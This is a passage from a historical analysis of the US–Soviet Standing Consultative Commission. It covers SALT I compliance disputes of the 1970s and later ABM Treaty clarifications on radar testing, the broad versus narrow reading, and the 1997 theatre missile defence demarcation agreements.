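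A leader can order a change at once, but is unlikely to spend long on the design of a silo door, as the commission's experts could. Graybeal recommended using the back channel to reinforce the SCC and never to replace it. He also saw a danger in negotiating one subject in two forums, because a government that does so is "likely to buy the same horse twice". He therefore thought the SCC was right to stop discussing the SS-19 when the SALT II negotiators took it up.

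He was equally firm that the United States should not make settling one complaint depend on settling another. His own government had not always followed this rule. Kissinger's paper records that in early 1975 it offered to modify the Minuteman shelters as part of arrangements to clear up other ambiguities. Such a trade makes a serious complaint wait for a weaker one and gives both governments a reason to collect grievances to exchange, though it can be tempting when each side wants something.

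The Soviets tended to match American complaints with their own. Buchheim said that they insisted on roughly equal numbers of topics, and Graybeal thought they had brought up America's abandoned Atlas and Titan launchers partly to keep the numbers even. A government considering a complaint therefore had to examine its own conduct first. Kissinger was uneasy about the Minuteman shelters for this reason. "If we saw them doing it, all hell would break loose," he told Ford. Graybeal said that a government deciding whether to complain should think two or three moves ahead, as in chess, and warned that anyone in a hurry to kick the Russians might turn out to have "a soft toe".

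### General and exact language

The strength of a complaint depends partly on the treaty's wording. In his paper, Kissinger told Ford that too much detail in the next treaty would only lead each side to work around the rules. At the meeting, Schlesinger drew the opposite lesson from the same complaints and asked for "a greater degree of precision".

The SS-19 supported both arguments. SALT I limited increases in the dimensions of a missile silo to 10–15 per cent. Soviet designers stayed within that limit but used the space inside the silo better, which let them fit a missile with about 50 per cent more volume than the SS-11. Graybeal worried that exact rules would be designed around in this way. But the Soviets had refused to define a "heavy" missile, so the United States had announced on its own that it would count any missile "significantly" larger than the existing light ones. It never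 told the Soviets what "significantly" meant, and they rejected the statement. Kissinger's paper conceded that this left little legal basis for claiming a violation. Schlesinger said that such one-sided statements "make you feel good, but not much else".

Graybeal's position was between the two. He wanted clear, agreed definitions of the things a treaty limited, but he preferred general terms for conduct such as concealment or forbidden testing. This was partly because exact terms might reveal what American sensors needed to detect.

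The SALT II negotiators left "deliberate concealment" fairly general but separated light missiles from heavy ones by weight, with the SS-19 as the upper limit for a light missile. Senator Glenn was still not satisfied. The United States had stated the limits it would apply to its own new missile, 90,000 kilograms at launch and 3,600 kilograms of payload, and the Soviets had not responded. Administration officials had told the committee that this silence meant the Soviets did not object. Graybeal advised the senators not to assume it meant agreement.

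## Raising and closing complaints: the record of the 1970s

Between 1973 and 1979, the United States raised eight questions about compliance with SALT I and the Soviet Union raised six. The State Department described all fourteen in a short public account in July 1979, a month after Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, and the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations reprinted the account with that autumn's hearing. The Defense Department paper of January 1976, preserved in Connor, covers nine of the fourteen and often gives more exact dates and fuller answers. The table draws on both documents.

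| Question | Rule at issue | Raised | Answer | Outcome | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New silos at Soviet missile fields | No new ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 | US, June 1973; in the SCC, early 1975 | They are launch-control posts | US accepts this, early 1977 | Explained |
| Concealment of weapons programmes | No deliberate concealment that impedes verification | US, early 1975 | No rule broken and no growing pattern | US sees no further growth, April 1975 | Stopped, in part |
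| SS-19 missile | No converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones | US, early 1975 | The agreement limits launchers, not missiles | SALT II negotiators take it over, April 1975 | Moved to negotiation |
| SA-5 air-defence radar | No testing of air-defence radars "in an ABM mode" | US, February 1975 | The radar was a test-range instrument | Activity stops; US closes the matter, April 1975 | Stopped |
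| Soviet report on surplus ABM test launchers | 1974 dismantling procedures | US, after July 1974 | Not reported | US asks for accurate reports in future | None reported |
| New ABM radar on Kamchatka | ABM test radars only at existing or agreed ranges | US, December 1975 | The range already existed in 1972 | Both sides agree which ranges count | Rule clarified |
| 41 old ICBM launchers | Dismantling within four months | Moscow admits the delay, early 1976, before the US can ask | Technical problems; completion by 1 June | US reports completion on time | Late performance |
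| Net over a test silo | No deliberate concealment that impedes verification | US, after seeing it in early 1977 | The rule does not apply | Soviets remove the net | Stopped |
| Shelters over Minuteman silos | No deliberate concealment that impedes verification | USSR, 1973; in the SCC, January 1975 | They keep off the weather | US shrinks them in 1977 and gives them up in May 1979 | Stopped |
| 177 Atlas and Titan I launchers | 1974 dismantling procedures | USSR, February 1975 | Out of use by 1966, so not covered | Discussion lapses, mid-1975 | Explained |
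| Radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | ABM radars only in permitted areas | USSR, April 1975 | It is for verification, space tracking and early warning | US believes it has removed the concern | Explained |
| Press leaks about the SCC | Privacy of proceedings | USSR, January 1975; again in March 1978 | Press speculation is not official; the public needs information | No formal complaint after March 1978 | Explained |
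| ABM radar site at Malmstrom, Montana | 1974 dismantling procedures | USSR, after late 1974 | Photographs from before and after the work | "Apparently resolved" | Explained |
| PAVE PAWS and other large radars | No base for a nationwide ABM defence | USSR, October 1978 | They are for early warning and space tracking | Soviets "took note" | Explained |

The last column is based on the last event the State Department reported in each case. Six questions ended when one side accepted the other's explanation or stopped contesting it. In four others, the conduct stopped wholly or in part. One question led to a clearer rule, one ended when a side met its obligation late, and one went to the SALT II negotiators. The State Department gave no answer or result for the Soviet report on surplus ABM launchers. Some of these classifications are debatable. The text of SALT II settled the arguments over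 the Minuteman shelters and the Atlas and Titan launchers, so both could also count as questions that went to negotiation.

Five of the six Soviet questions ended with an American explanation, but only one of the eight American questions ended with a Soviet explanation. The Soviet complaints may have been weaker. Graybeal thought only the one about the Minuteman shelters was real and legitimate. But the reports that the American explanations had worked came from the US government, which had given them.

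### New silos at Soviet missile fields

When Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I, the Soviet Union had about 90 silos under construction, and the United States had included all of them in its estimate of 1,618 Soviet launchers. Early in 1973 Soviet crews began digging more silos of a different design, which would violate the freeze if they were for missiles.

After Nixon raised the matter with Brezhnev that June, the two governments exchanged several notes. The Soviets replied that the silos were reinforced launch-control posts. American officials had already guessed this but could not confirm it. Over the next eighteen months, Soviet crews dug more silos of the same type near older control posts, and American analysts came to think the Soviet explanation was probably true.

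By then American officials accepted that the silos were probably control posts, but feared that the Soviet Union could later turn them into launchers. There would be about 150 of them if construction continued in the same pattern across the whole missile force. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical paper from a conservative research institute, conversion was plausible because the silos were reportedly cylindrical and had the blow-away doors and suspension equipment of a missile launcher. The United States raised this concern at the SCC's special session from 28 January to 13 February 1975. The Soviets repeated that the silos were control posts and could not launch missiles.

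The question was still open a year later. According to the Defense Department, analysts had found no feature of the silos that clearly ruled out conversion, and the Soviets had not agreed to add one that satellites could see. Early in 1977 the United States closed the discussion because the silos were in use as control posts. The State Department reported no new design feature or Soviet promise that would prevent conversion. It said the United States would watch for activity that might justify reopening the matter.

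The United States had in effect settled what the silos were, and it relied on its satellites to detect any attempt to arm them. This was a sensible risk, because the Soviets could hardly have armed 150 silos unseen. Even the Heritage Foundation thought it implausible that they would try.

### The SA-5 radar

The Soviet Union had deployed the SA-5, an air-defence system, around some 110 urban areas. The ABM Treaty did not limit defences against aircraft, but it forbade giving them the ability to counter long-range missiles or testing them "in an ABM mode", because a large air-defence network with upgraded radars and interceptors could become the nationwide missile defence that the treaty banned. Graybeal ranked the SA-5 complaint as the most important of the eight American complaints.

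By early 1975 American analysts were reasonably confident that an SA-5 radar had been tracking ballistic missiles as they fell towards the Sary Shagan test range. The United States raised this suspicion late in the special session. When the commission met again that spring, the Soviets denied that they had tested any air-defence radar in an ABM mode. They said the radar was serving as an instrument for the test range, which the treaty allowed.

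The tracking had already stopped. American sensors did not detect it in any missile test after late February, within weeks of the question. In late April the United States said it was willing to consider the matter closed. It added that it assumed both sides now agreed that using an operational air-defence radar in this way would be inconsistent with the treaty. The Soviets later said the issue was settled, but neither American account reports that they accepted the assumption. The commission did not define "in an ABM mode" until 1978, in an agreed statement.

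The timing suggests that the question made the Soviets stop. The Heritage Foundation had a different explanation, that they had already collected the data they wanted in more than a dozen tests before the United States complained. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* repeats the figure but also cites the analyst Duffy, who thought the complaint debatable from the start because the SA-5 was a marginal weapon against ballistic missiles. The State Department added that a real upgrade would have needed extensive, visible changes to the rest of the system, and that none had appeared.

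According to Everard, the Soviets operated the radar during missile tests again in 1985, and stopped again after the United States complained in the SCC. The second halt makes it more likely that the complaints had an effect, since a single halt could have been a coincidence.

### Statements that bound nobody

The Soviet defence of the SA-5 drew partly on an American statement. On 7 April 1972, during the SALT I talks, the US delegation had announced its own interpretation of "tested in an ABM mode", which exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation. The statement never became an agreed text, but three years later the Soviets described their radar in the same terms. Graybeal told the senators that the statement "may have hurt us". Buchheim had noticed that the Soviets studied such statements and framed their answers to fit them, though they did not treat them as binding.

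In the case of the SS-19, the United States tried to hold the Soviets to a statement they had rejected. The American negotiators had wanted to keep the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile, out of silos built for the smaller SS-11. Graybeal said that the agreed limit on silo dimensions achieved this, but that "no one should have dreamed" it would solve the problem of the SS-19. To fill the gap, the American delegation had announced its own definition of a heavy missile on the last day of the talks.

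Early in 1975, the United States argued in the SCC that the SS-19 was heavy under this statement, and that any larger missile must also count as heavy. The Soviets replied that the Interim Agreement limited launchers, not missiles, and that the two governments had dealt with the subject in 1972. In April both sides agreed to leave it to the SALT II negotiators. The United States gained a firm limit in SALT II, but only by accepting the SS-19.

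The Defense Department paper in Connor accuses the Soviets of "utter disregard" for the American statement. It concedes that the SS-19 broke no provision and suggests the word "circumvention" instead. Under the Soviet interpretation, a missile only slightly smaller than the SS-9 could replace a light one, which would make the rule against conversion meaningless.

Senator Jacob Javits suggested that a government could make better use of unilateral statements by announcing what it intended to do itself, so that the other side could not later object that it had no warning. Graybeal and Buchheim agreed that this could be useful. The SS-19 statement instead tried to limit what the Soviet Union could do, which required Soviet consent.

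### Forty-one launchers behind schedule

In one case the Soviets admitted fault. To stay within the limits, they had to dismantle older land-based SS-7 and SS-8 launchers as their new missile submarines entered service. The work had to begin when a submarine left port for its sea trials and finish within four months. By early 1976 the Soviets had 51 launchers to dismantle, and American officials could see that the Soviets would miss the deadline.

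Washington decided to complain, but before it did, the Soviets acknowledged that 41 launchers were late. They gave technical reasons for the delay and promised to finish by 1 June. They also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement missiles begin sea trials until they had finished. Howard Stoertz of the CIA thought the admission must have been difficult for them and would have needed approval from the top leadership. The pause in sea trials mattered more to the United States than the admission, because it kept the Soviets from adding new launchers while the old ones were overdue.

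Officials disagreed with Senator Muskie over whether the delay had violated SALT I. Graybeal called it a clear violation of the commission's dismantling procedures, the only one he knew of, but said he knew of no Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty or the Interim Agreement. Raymond McCrory of the CIA explained that the agreement limited the number of operational launchers, that the Soviets had not exceeded that limit, and that the four-month deadline appeared only in the procedures. Muskie suggested that the procedures defined what the agreement required, so missing the deadline was at least a technical breach of the agreement. McCrory answered that he was not a lawyer. Muskie had a point, because the agreement called for the procedures, and Graybeal then confirmed that they were legally binding.

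It is also unclear when the Soviets finished. The State Department reported that they met both conditions. But on 21 September 1979, four days before the hearing, the columnist Jack Anderson wrote in the *Washington Post* that the Soviets had falsely declared the work complete in June. Citing American intelligence, he said they did not finish until October. Asked about the column, Graybeal said the Soviets "did eventually get back on schedule", and the published transcript omits what came next.

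The State Department conceded "minor procedural discrepancies" at some sites but said none of the launchers could fire a missile or quickly return to use. Both versions may be true if the launchers were useless by June but crews had not completed every step on the list. Graybeal called the procedures very rigorous and said the Americans had obtained about 80 per cent of what they first asked for. He also thought that monitoring every detail of nearly dismantled sites was a poor use of intelligence resources.

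### Shelters over Minuteman silos

Since 1962 American crews had put shelters over Minuteman silos to keep the weather out during construction and modernisation. The early ones covered 28 or 65 square metres. From 1973 crews used prefabricated shelters of about 250 square metres while they strengthened the silos, because curing concrete and some of the welding required suitable conditions. Four to twelve of these were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks.

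The Soviets argued that the shelters were deliberate concealment and had to be removed. The United States replied that it was only protecting the silos from the weather. Each side could cite part of the rule, which banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification but did not require changes to existing construction practices.

The American position was awkward because the United States was also complaining about Soviet covers in the special session of 1975. It cited concealment at missile test ranges, a cover over equipment at an ABM test range, and covers over the hulls of submarines under construction. The Soviets answered much as the Americans had. They said their shipyards were following past practice and that American shipyards used covers too.

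Early in 1977, after both sides had confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification, the United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half. The Soviets said the smaller shelters still impeded verification. The United States replied that it had always complied with the agreement and did not need to do more.

In November 1978 the Soviets tried again in the SALT II negotiations, with a stronger argument. SALT II would put a separate limit on missiles with several warheads, so each side had to be able to tell a silo for the single-warhead Minuteman II from one for the Minuteman III, which carried three. The Soviets said the shelters made this harder. In May 1979 the United States stopped using them, and the two sides recorded in SALT II that neither would put such shelters over its ICBM silos.

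The Soviets needed six years to get the Americans to remove the shelters, whereas the Americans had settled the SA-5 question within about three months. Stopping was probably easier for the Soviets, who only had to do without one radar during missile tests, while the Americans had a construction programme to finish. Neither government admitted a violation. The commission could not rule on who was right, so each could change its conduct and still deny any wrongdoing. The Soviets likewise took down a net that American analysts had seen over a test silo in 1977, while maintaining that the rule did not apply.

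### Test ranges and warning radars

The dispute over Kamchatka arose from a list of test ranges that the two sides had never agreed on. The ABM Treaty allowed test radars at "current" test ranges but did not name the ranges. Shortly before signing, the Americans gave the Soviets a list of both countries' ranges that omitted Kamchatka. The Soviets would neither confirm nor correct the list, saying that each side's own satellites and sensors would prevent any misunderstanding.

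The Americans asked about the new radar on Kamchatka in December 1975, and the Soviets replied within eleven days. They said an instrumented range had existed there in 1972, and an older ABM radar on the site supported this claim. The United States accepted it. In return, the Soviets acknowledged that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan were their only ABM test ranges, and the commission clarified how either side could establish another.

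The United States found it easier to answer Soviet questions about American sites, because it could show the sites without exposing intelligence sources. It produced before-and-after photographs of the unfinished ABM site at Malmstrom. It also supplied facts about the 177 Atlas and Titan launchers, more than 85 per cent of which were by then in private hands or on lease to state and local governments. Graybeal said that Soviet officials could read in county records that a silo had become a house or a bar, or drive out and look at it. Buchheim warned that the Soviets would never accept this as verification and would insist on national technical means.

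The last new Soviet question, in October 1978, concerned PAVE PAWS, two large phased-array radars at Otis Air Force Base in Massachusetts and Beale Air Force Base in California. The United States was building them to warn of submarine-launched missiles. The Soviets worried that, together with other large American radars, they could provide a base for a nationwide missile defense. The United States replied that PAVE PAWS would replace obsolete warning radars and also track objects in space, and it handed over technical information, much of it already public. The Soviets "took note" of this, which did not commit them to agreeing.

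### The argument over "resolved"

Muskie complained that officials told the public every question had been satisfactorily resolved. "But what does that mean?" he asked. He thought people were more likely to believe a specific charge than a general assurance, and critics of SALT had made many specific charges.

One criticism was that the United States had often closed a question by accepting the Soviet position. The record supports this in three of the eight American cases. The United States accepted the Soviet account of the new silos and of the Kamchatka range, and at the hearing Senator Charles Percy said that it had accepted the Soviet definition of a heavy missile in SALT II. The Heritage Foundation also criticized how the concealment question was closed. It asked whether some concealment was continuing if there was no longer an "expanding pattern" of it. This was a fair question, because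 the Defense Department had written only that some of the earlier practices had ceased.

In a 1979 speech, *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*, Senator Jake Garn accused several administrations of deliberately hiding Soviet violations from the public. His list included the SS-19, the late launchers and the 150 silos. He also said the Soviets had enlarged their missile silos beyond the 15 per cent limit and had tested the SA-5 missile itself against ballistic missiles. But the Heritage paper says American intelligence had not detected any increase in silo size beyond the limit, and the State Department said it had seen no such test of the missile. Garn sat on the Senate's intelligence committee and may have known things he could not reveal, but his speech offers no evidence for either claim.

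The critics were also less independent of one another than they appear. Everard quotes a series of criticisms from the *Congressional Record* that are worded almost the same as those in the Heritage paper. Both texts also date the procedures for dismantling surplus ABM test launchers to July 1972, two years too early. The error makes Soviet conduct look worse than it was, because the Soviets had put the launchers out of use before any detailed rules existed. The American complaint was that the Soviets later reported, wrongly, that they had followed the rules.

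The SA-5 and the SS-19 would have been better examples of delay for Senator Humphrey than the launch-control silos. The United States took ten months to complain about the SA-5 radar after linking its signal to missile flights, and some 21 months to complain about the SS-19 after the missile's first test. The Defense Department explained that analysts had become reasonably sure of the SA-5 only by early 1975, but its claim that the president had challenged the Soviets "at an early date" is still generous. The United States brought no compliance complaints to the SCC in the commission's first year and a half of meetings, then brought four to one special session. Officials seem to have been slow to start using the commission for complaints but quicker once they had, as with the Kamchatka radar.

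Buchheim defended the record in a written answer to Percy, saying that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the practice or new information had removed the American concern. This is true of most of the eight cases, but not of the SS-19, which the Soviets kept deploying. His answer also does not show that the critics were wrong about who gave way. A better reply to them is that accepting a true explanation is not a defeat. On the silos, American analysts had used their own evidence to reach the same conclusion as the Soviets.

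Nobody can check the Defense Department's claim that doubtful activities would have grown if the United States had not challenged them. The Heritage Foundation thought even trivial infractions mattered because they revealed how the Soviets approached agreements in general. According to Everard, the real disagreement was that the State Department treated each complaint as a way to maintain a working relationship, while the critics took the complaints together as evidence that the Soviets could not be trusted.

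### A record written by one side

The State Department was describing complaints that its own government had made or answered, when the administration wanted the Senate to approve SALT II. Its facts largely match those in the Defense Department paper, written under a different president, but the judgements differ more. In 1976 the Defense Department found no clear Soviet violation, but called the SA-5 activity the "one debatable exception" and thought that "circumvention" might describe it. In 1979 the State Department called the activity "ambiguous". Officials wrote both papers to answer doubts in Congress, so their agreement on the facts is weaker support than agreement between two independent accounts would be.

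The published account gives the Soviet side only in American paraphrase. Where the State Department wrote that "we believe" a Soviet concern had ended, or that a question was "apparently resolved", it was partly guessing whether the other government was satisfied. The committee also received a much longer top-secret history, dated 20 July 1979, that included the intelligence behind each question, but did not publish it. The declassified minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission from June 1974 are far more detailed, but they date from seven months before either side raised a compliance complaint there.

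The fourteen questions also leave out six charges that the State Department listed as examined but not raised, including mobile ABM radars and the use of lasers to blind American satellites. The Heritage Foundation, citing *Aviation Week*, doubted that pipeline fires explained the supposed laser attacks, because the energy was 10 to 1,000 times what a missile launch or a fire would produce. The published papers do not settle that dispute.

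American accounts also could not include Soviet activity that American sensors had missed. Garn said nobody knew how successful Soviet concealment had been, "because we won't find the good ones". The table therefore cannot give a rate of Soviet compliance.

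## Updating the rules when technology changes: the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty left some of its rules for the SCC to finish. Article VIII required each side to destroy or dismantle surplus equipment "under agreed procedures", which did not yet exist. Article VII let both sides modernise and replace their ABM systems, but it gave no way to tell a replacement from an addition. The commission's dismantling procedures of July 1974 dealt with the first gap, and a protocol of 1976 added rules on replacement.

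On the day the 1974 procedures were signed, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the protocol that cut each country's ABM sites to one, according to an *Editorial Note* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's documentary history. Unlike the procedures, the protocol needed ratification because it changed one of the treaty's limits.

Article XIV of the treaty required a joint review every five years. The commission itself conducted the first two. It held a special session for the first from 4 to 21 November 1977, according to the communiqué of the Standing Consultative Commission (1977), and completed the second in December 1982. The third, in August 1988, was much less technical. William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation. In *National Security Decision Directive 313*, reprinted in *Foreign Relations of the United States*,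 Reagan instructed the delegates to seek the dismantling of Soviet radars at Krasnoyarsk and Gomel, and to avoid technical talks and discussion of the articles' precise legal meaning. The review lasted eight days and ended with the United States accusing the Soviet Union of violations in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988).

### "Tested in an ABM mode"

Under Article II of the treaty, a missile or radar was part of an ABM system if a country had built and deployed it for that purpose, or if it was "of a type tested in an ABM mode". Article VI forbade testing any other missile, launcher or radar in an ABM mode. If Soviet crews tested an air-defence missile against a long-range missile even once, every missile of that type might legally count as an ABM interceptor, including those around Soviet cities where the treaty allowed no interceptors.

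In April 1972 the American delegation proposed criteria for such a test, which *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) reproduces. A missile would qualify if a crew fired it at a target flying like a strategic missile, fired it higher than defence against aircraft required, or tested it together with ABM equipment at the same range. A radar would qualify if it measured such a target during re-entry or took measurements in conjunction with an ABM test. The Soviets did not adopt these criteria, and some Americans, including Graybeal, saw advantages in keeping the phrase general.

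The Pentagon also had a rule of thumb for its own tests. Its research director, John Foster, told the Senate in 1972 that a test should count as non-ABM if the target flew no faster than 2 kilometres per second and the interception took place no higher than 40 kilometres. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), officials thought a test outside this "Foster box" needed a closer review, but they did not assume it was a violation.

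The two governments could not agree on what the radar was doing in the SA-5 complaint of 1975, because they had no shared definition of testing "in an ABM mode". On 1 November 1978 Buchheim and Ustinov initialled an Agreed Statement on Articles II, IV and VI. Its text was still classified in 2000, but the US government has described its main rule. A radar is tested in an ABM mode if it tracks and guides an ABM interceptor, or if it tracks strategic missiles in conjunction with an ABM radar that is guiding one. Tracking alone is not enough, so the Americans had accepted a narrower definition than their own of 1972, under which measuring a re-entering missile would have been sufficient.

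The commissioners also made matching statements about how to apply the text. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) exempted radars "constructed and used only as instrumentation equipment" for testing weapons. The word "only" ruled out the argument the Soviets had used for the SA-5 radar, which was built for air defence.

The statement also specified where instrumentation radars could be located. It used a measure from 1972 called "potential", a radar's average emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. The threshold was three million, the figure the two sides had assigned to the smaller of two large ABM radars allowed at a missile field. A radar with a 200-square-metre antenna and an average power of 15,000 watts would be exactly at this threshold.

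Phased-array instrumentation radars with a power-aperture product above three million watt-square meters were allowed only at ABM test ranges. Weaker ones that measured strategic missiles were also allowed where test missiles came down. Weaker ones that did not measure strategic missiles were allowed anywhere, as were instrumentation radars without a phased array. To apply these rules, the two sides had to know which places were test ranges, a question they had taken up after the Kamchatka complaint.

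Buchheim's statement also allowed early-warning and space-tracking radars to track strategic missiles as part of their normal operation. If a missile merely passed through another radar's field of view, neither side would count that as tracking. The commissioners left remaining doubts about individual radars to the SCC. The new rules applied from the day the commissioners initialled the text, without ratification.

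### Switching off air defences during missile tests

The 1978 statement also restricted testing air-defence and ABM equipment together at the same range. Further Soviet use of air-defence radars at Sary Shagan worried the Americans, and the commissioners signed a stricter rule on 6 June 1985. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985), neither side would launch a strategic missile towards an ABM test range, or an ABM interceptor from one, while air-defence components there were operating.

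The rule made an exception for a hostile or unidentified aircraft that appeared unexpectedly during a launch. A country that used this exception had to notify the other and describe the circumstances as soon as possible, and within thirty days. It could then provide more information or hold consultations.

The new rule was easier to monitor than the 1978 definition because analysts only had to know whether an air-defence radar was on during a launch, not whether it was helping an ABM radar. But both sides gave up some harmless activity, since a crew could break the rule by leaving a radar on for no military purpose.

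The agreed texts did not stop the accusations. In February 1990 the administration of George H. W. Bush reported that the Soviet Union had "probably" violated the ban on testing air-defence radars in an ABM mode. It based the charge on the American criteria of 1972, and acknowledged that it knew of no violations of the definition the commission had agreed on in 1978.

### The broad and narrow readings

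In March 1983 Reagan called for a nationwide defence against missiles. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors in space. Article V of the treaty banned developing and testing mobile and space-based defences, as well as deploying them. Late in 1985 the administration adopted a "broad" reading, under which this ban did not apply to systems using new physical principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, wrote the legal case for this reading.

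The argument started with Article II, which defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Sofaer took this list to be the whole definition, so Article V would cover only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972. Supporters of the traditional, "narrow" reading took "currently" to mean that the list only gave examples, so they counted a laser in orbit as an ABM system if its purpose was to destroy strategic missiles.

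Both sides also relied on Agreed Statement D, which the negotiators initialled with the treaty. It said that if ABM systems "based on other physical principles" were "created in the future", the two countries were to discuss specific limits in the SCC and adopt them as amendments. Sofaer argued that nobody could create a system without developing and testing it, so the treaty must allow both. He added that the statement would be redundant if the treaty's ordinary rules already covered new technology.

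The answer to the first point was that the statement opened by referring to Article III, which covered fixed land-based sites. The treaty allowed each side to develop and test fixed ABM equipment at its ranges, so a country could create a new system there even though Article V banned testing one in space. The answer to the redundancy point was that Article III banned new kinds of fixed system only by implication, and the statement made that ban explicit.

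The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* called the broad reading "if anything, more reasonable", partly because the treaty treated advanced technologies differently from older ones. It also objected that the narrow reading barred the United States from testing space-based interceptors under real conditions. That was a reason to change the treaty, but it had little bearing on how to interpret it.

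The history of the negotiations supports the narrow reading. In 1971 Nixon instructed his delegation to seek a ban on all mobile ABM systems, whatever their technology. Graybeal, then a negotiator, asked Viktor Karpov whether the wording of Article V would cover "any type of present or future components", and Karpov confirmed that it would. Paul Nitze was the only American negotiator to endorse the broad reading, and he had supported the narrow one until the autumn of 1985. Most of this record is in American documents, so it is weaker evidence of what the Soviet government understood, but that government also insisted on the narrow reading once the dispute began.

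The SCC was poorly suited to settling the matter, even though Statement D mentioned its founding article. Under the statement, the parties were to discuss limits on new systems there, but the Reagan administration wanted freedom to test them. The administration also kept its actual tests within the narrow reading as a matter of policy, so the Soviets could object to its legal theory but could not point to a test that clearly broke the rule as they understood it.

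Much of the dispute was also about the US Constitution. Senators wanted to know whether a president could abandon the meaning the Senate had accepted when it approved a treaty, a question on which the SCC had no say. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the negotiating record and concluded that Sofaer's analysis was seriously wrong. Sofaer had already withdrawn his claim that the Senate's 1972 debates supported him. Late in 1987 Congress passed a version of an amendment by Nunn and Senator Carl Levin that barred tests beyond the narrow reading, and renewed similar limits in the following years.

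The dispute between the governments became part of a larger bargain over offensive weapons. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev wanted to confine testing of space-based defences to the laboratory. According to *The Reykjavik Summit* in the Los Angeles Times, Secretary of State George Shultz said this would keep the American programme from going forward "at all forcefully". The newspaper thought Gorbachev had implicitly conceded that the existing treaty allowed the programme, but he may equally have wanted explicit wording because Washington had begun to dispute the old text.

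Until September 1989, Moscow refused to sign a START agreement unless the two sides first settled how to read the ABM Treaty. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

### Separating theatre from strategic missile defence

The next problem came from shorter-range missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of Scuds at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot batteries had limited success against them. The United States was already developing better theatre missile defences, which counter missiles used within a region. The ABM Treaty limited these, like air defences, only if they could counter "strategic ballistic missiles", a term it did not define.

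The only guide to which missiles were strategic was SALT I, which had counted the Soviet SS-N-5, a submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. If every missile with at least that range was strategic, then a defence against China's CSS-2, which could fly 3,500 kilometres, was an ABM system. By the 1990s both treaty parties had retired their older short-range submarine missiles, so the standard no longer matched their strategic forces.

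The United States proposed in the SCC that an interceptor should count as an ABM weapon only if it had demonstrated the ability to destroy a target flying faster than 5 kilometres per second. Russia proposed a threshold of 3 kilometres per second and wanted to cap the interceptor's own speed at the same figure. It also rejected the requirement that the ability be demonstrated, because an American interceptor might work against Russian missiles even if nobody had tested that ability. The United States refused a general cap on interceptor speed because the cap would have ruled out two designs for the US Navy, though not the Army's most advanced system, Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD).

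The commission could not resolve this disagreement by itself. Its discussions stopped for the first half of 1995, after Republicans won control of Congress and asked President Bill Clinton to suspend them. A group of senators complained that detailed limits on theatre missile defence (TMD) would end up "transforming the ABM Treaty into an ABM/TMD treaty". In May 1995 Clinton and President Boris Yeltsin agreed on general principles, and by November the two governments had settled the rule for slower interceptors. They still disagreed about faster ones until the presidents met in Helsinki in March 1997.

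The commission's delegates then turned the Helsinki terms into legal text. They finished on 21 August, at the end of their 55th session, according to the statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997). On 26 September the American and Russian commissioners and representatives of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two Agreed Statements.

The First Agreed Statement covered interceptors with a demonstrated speed of up to 3 kilometres per second. These complied with the treaty automatically if their test targets flew no faster than 5 kilometres per second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres. The Second Agreed Statement covered faster interceptors. It set the same limits on their targets and banned interceptors based in space, but each country still had to judge whether its own faster systems complied under the 1978 definition.

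The two target limits are nearly equivalent, because a missile on an efficient path needs a speed of about 5 kilometres per second to travel 3,500 kilometres. It needs about 7 kilometres per second to travel 10,000 kilometres. The table applies the rules to THAAD and one of the Navy designs, using speeds from the Congressional Research Service.

| Interceptor | Test target | Result |
|---|---|---|
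| THAAD, about 2.8 km/s | Resembles the CSS-2: 5 km/s and 3,500 km | Complies automatically |
| THAAD, about 2.8 km/s | Resembles a modern strategic missile: 7 km/s or more | Loses its automatic clearance |
| Navy design, about 4.5 km/s | Resembles the CSS-2: 5 km/s and 3,500 km | Test allowed; the United States judges the system itself |
| Navy design, about 4.5 km/s | Resembles a modern strategic missile: 7 km/s or more | Test forbidden |

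In the second case, a test against a strategic target would probably have made the US THAAD system's interceptor an ABM interceptor under Article II. Since THAAD was a mobile land-based system, Article V would then have banned it altogether.

The third case left the most room for argument because the parties promised further consultations in the SCC as technology developed. Some Russian observers took this to mean that the United States needed Russia's agreement to deploy a faster system. The Clinton administration denied that Russia had such a veto. To ease Russian concerns, the parties also agreed to exchange information about their theatre defences, including THAAD and the Russian and Ukrainian S-300V.

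### Why the 1997 agreements never took effect

In 1994, Congress passed a law that said any agreement substantively modifying the ABM Treaty would not bind the United States without the Senate's consent. Clinton accepted that the two Agreed Statements were amendments, but argued that the accompanying memorandum on successor states was not. The Senate then required him to submit the memorandum as a condition of its approval of another treaty.

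The two statements could enter into force only together with that memorandum. Clinton planned to send the package to the Senate after the Russian parliament approved START II, a further treaty on offensive weapons. Some opponents welcomed the coming vote as a chance to attack the ABM Treaty. They thought the treaty prevented the United States from defending its territory and did not want to prolong it.

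The Russian parliament approved START II in April 2000, but American plans had changed by then. In July 1999 Clinton had signed a law committing the country to a national missile defence. He listed adherence to a renegotiated ABM Treaty among the criteria for deploying one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Ballistic Missile Defense Timeline*. His administration was seeking larger changes to the treaty and never submitted the 1997 agreements. When the United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002, the distinction between theatre and strategic defences no longer had a legal purpose.

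### What the commissioners could change

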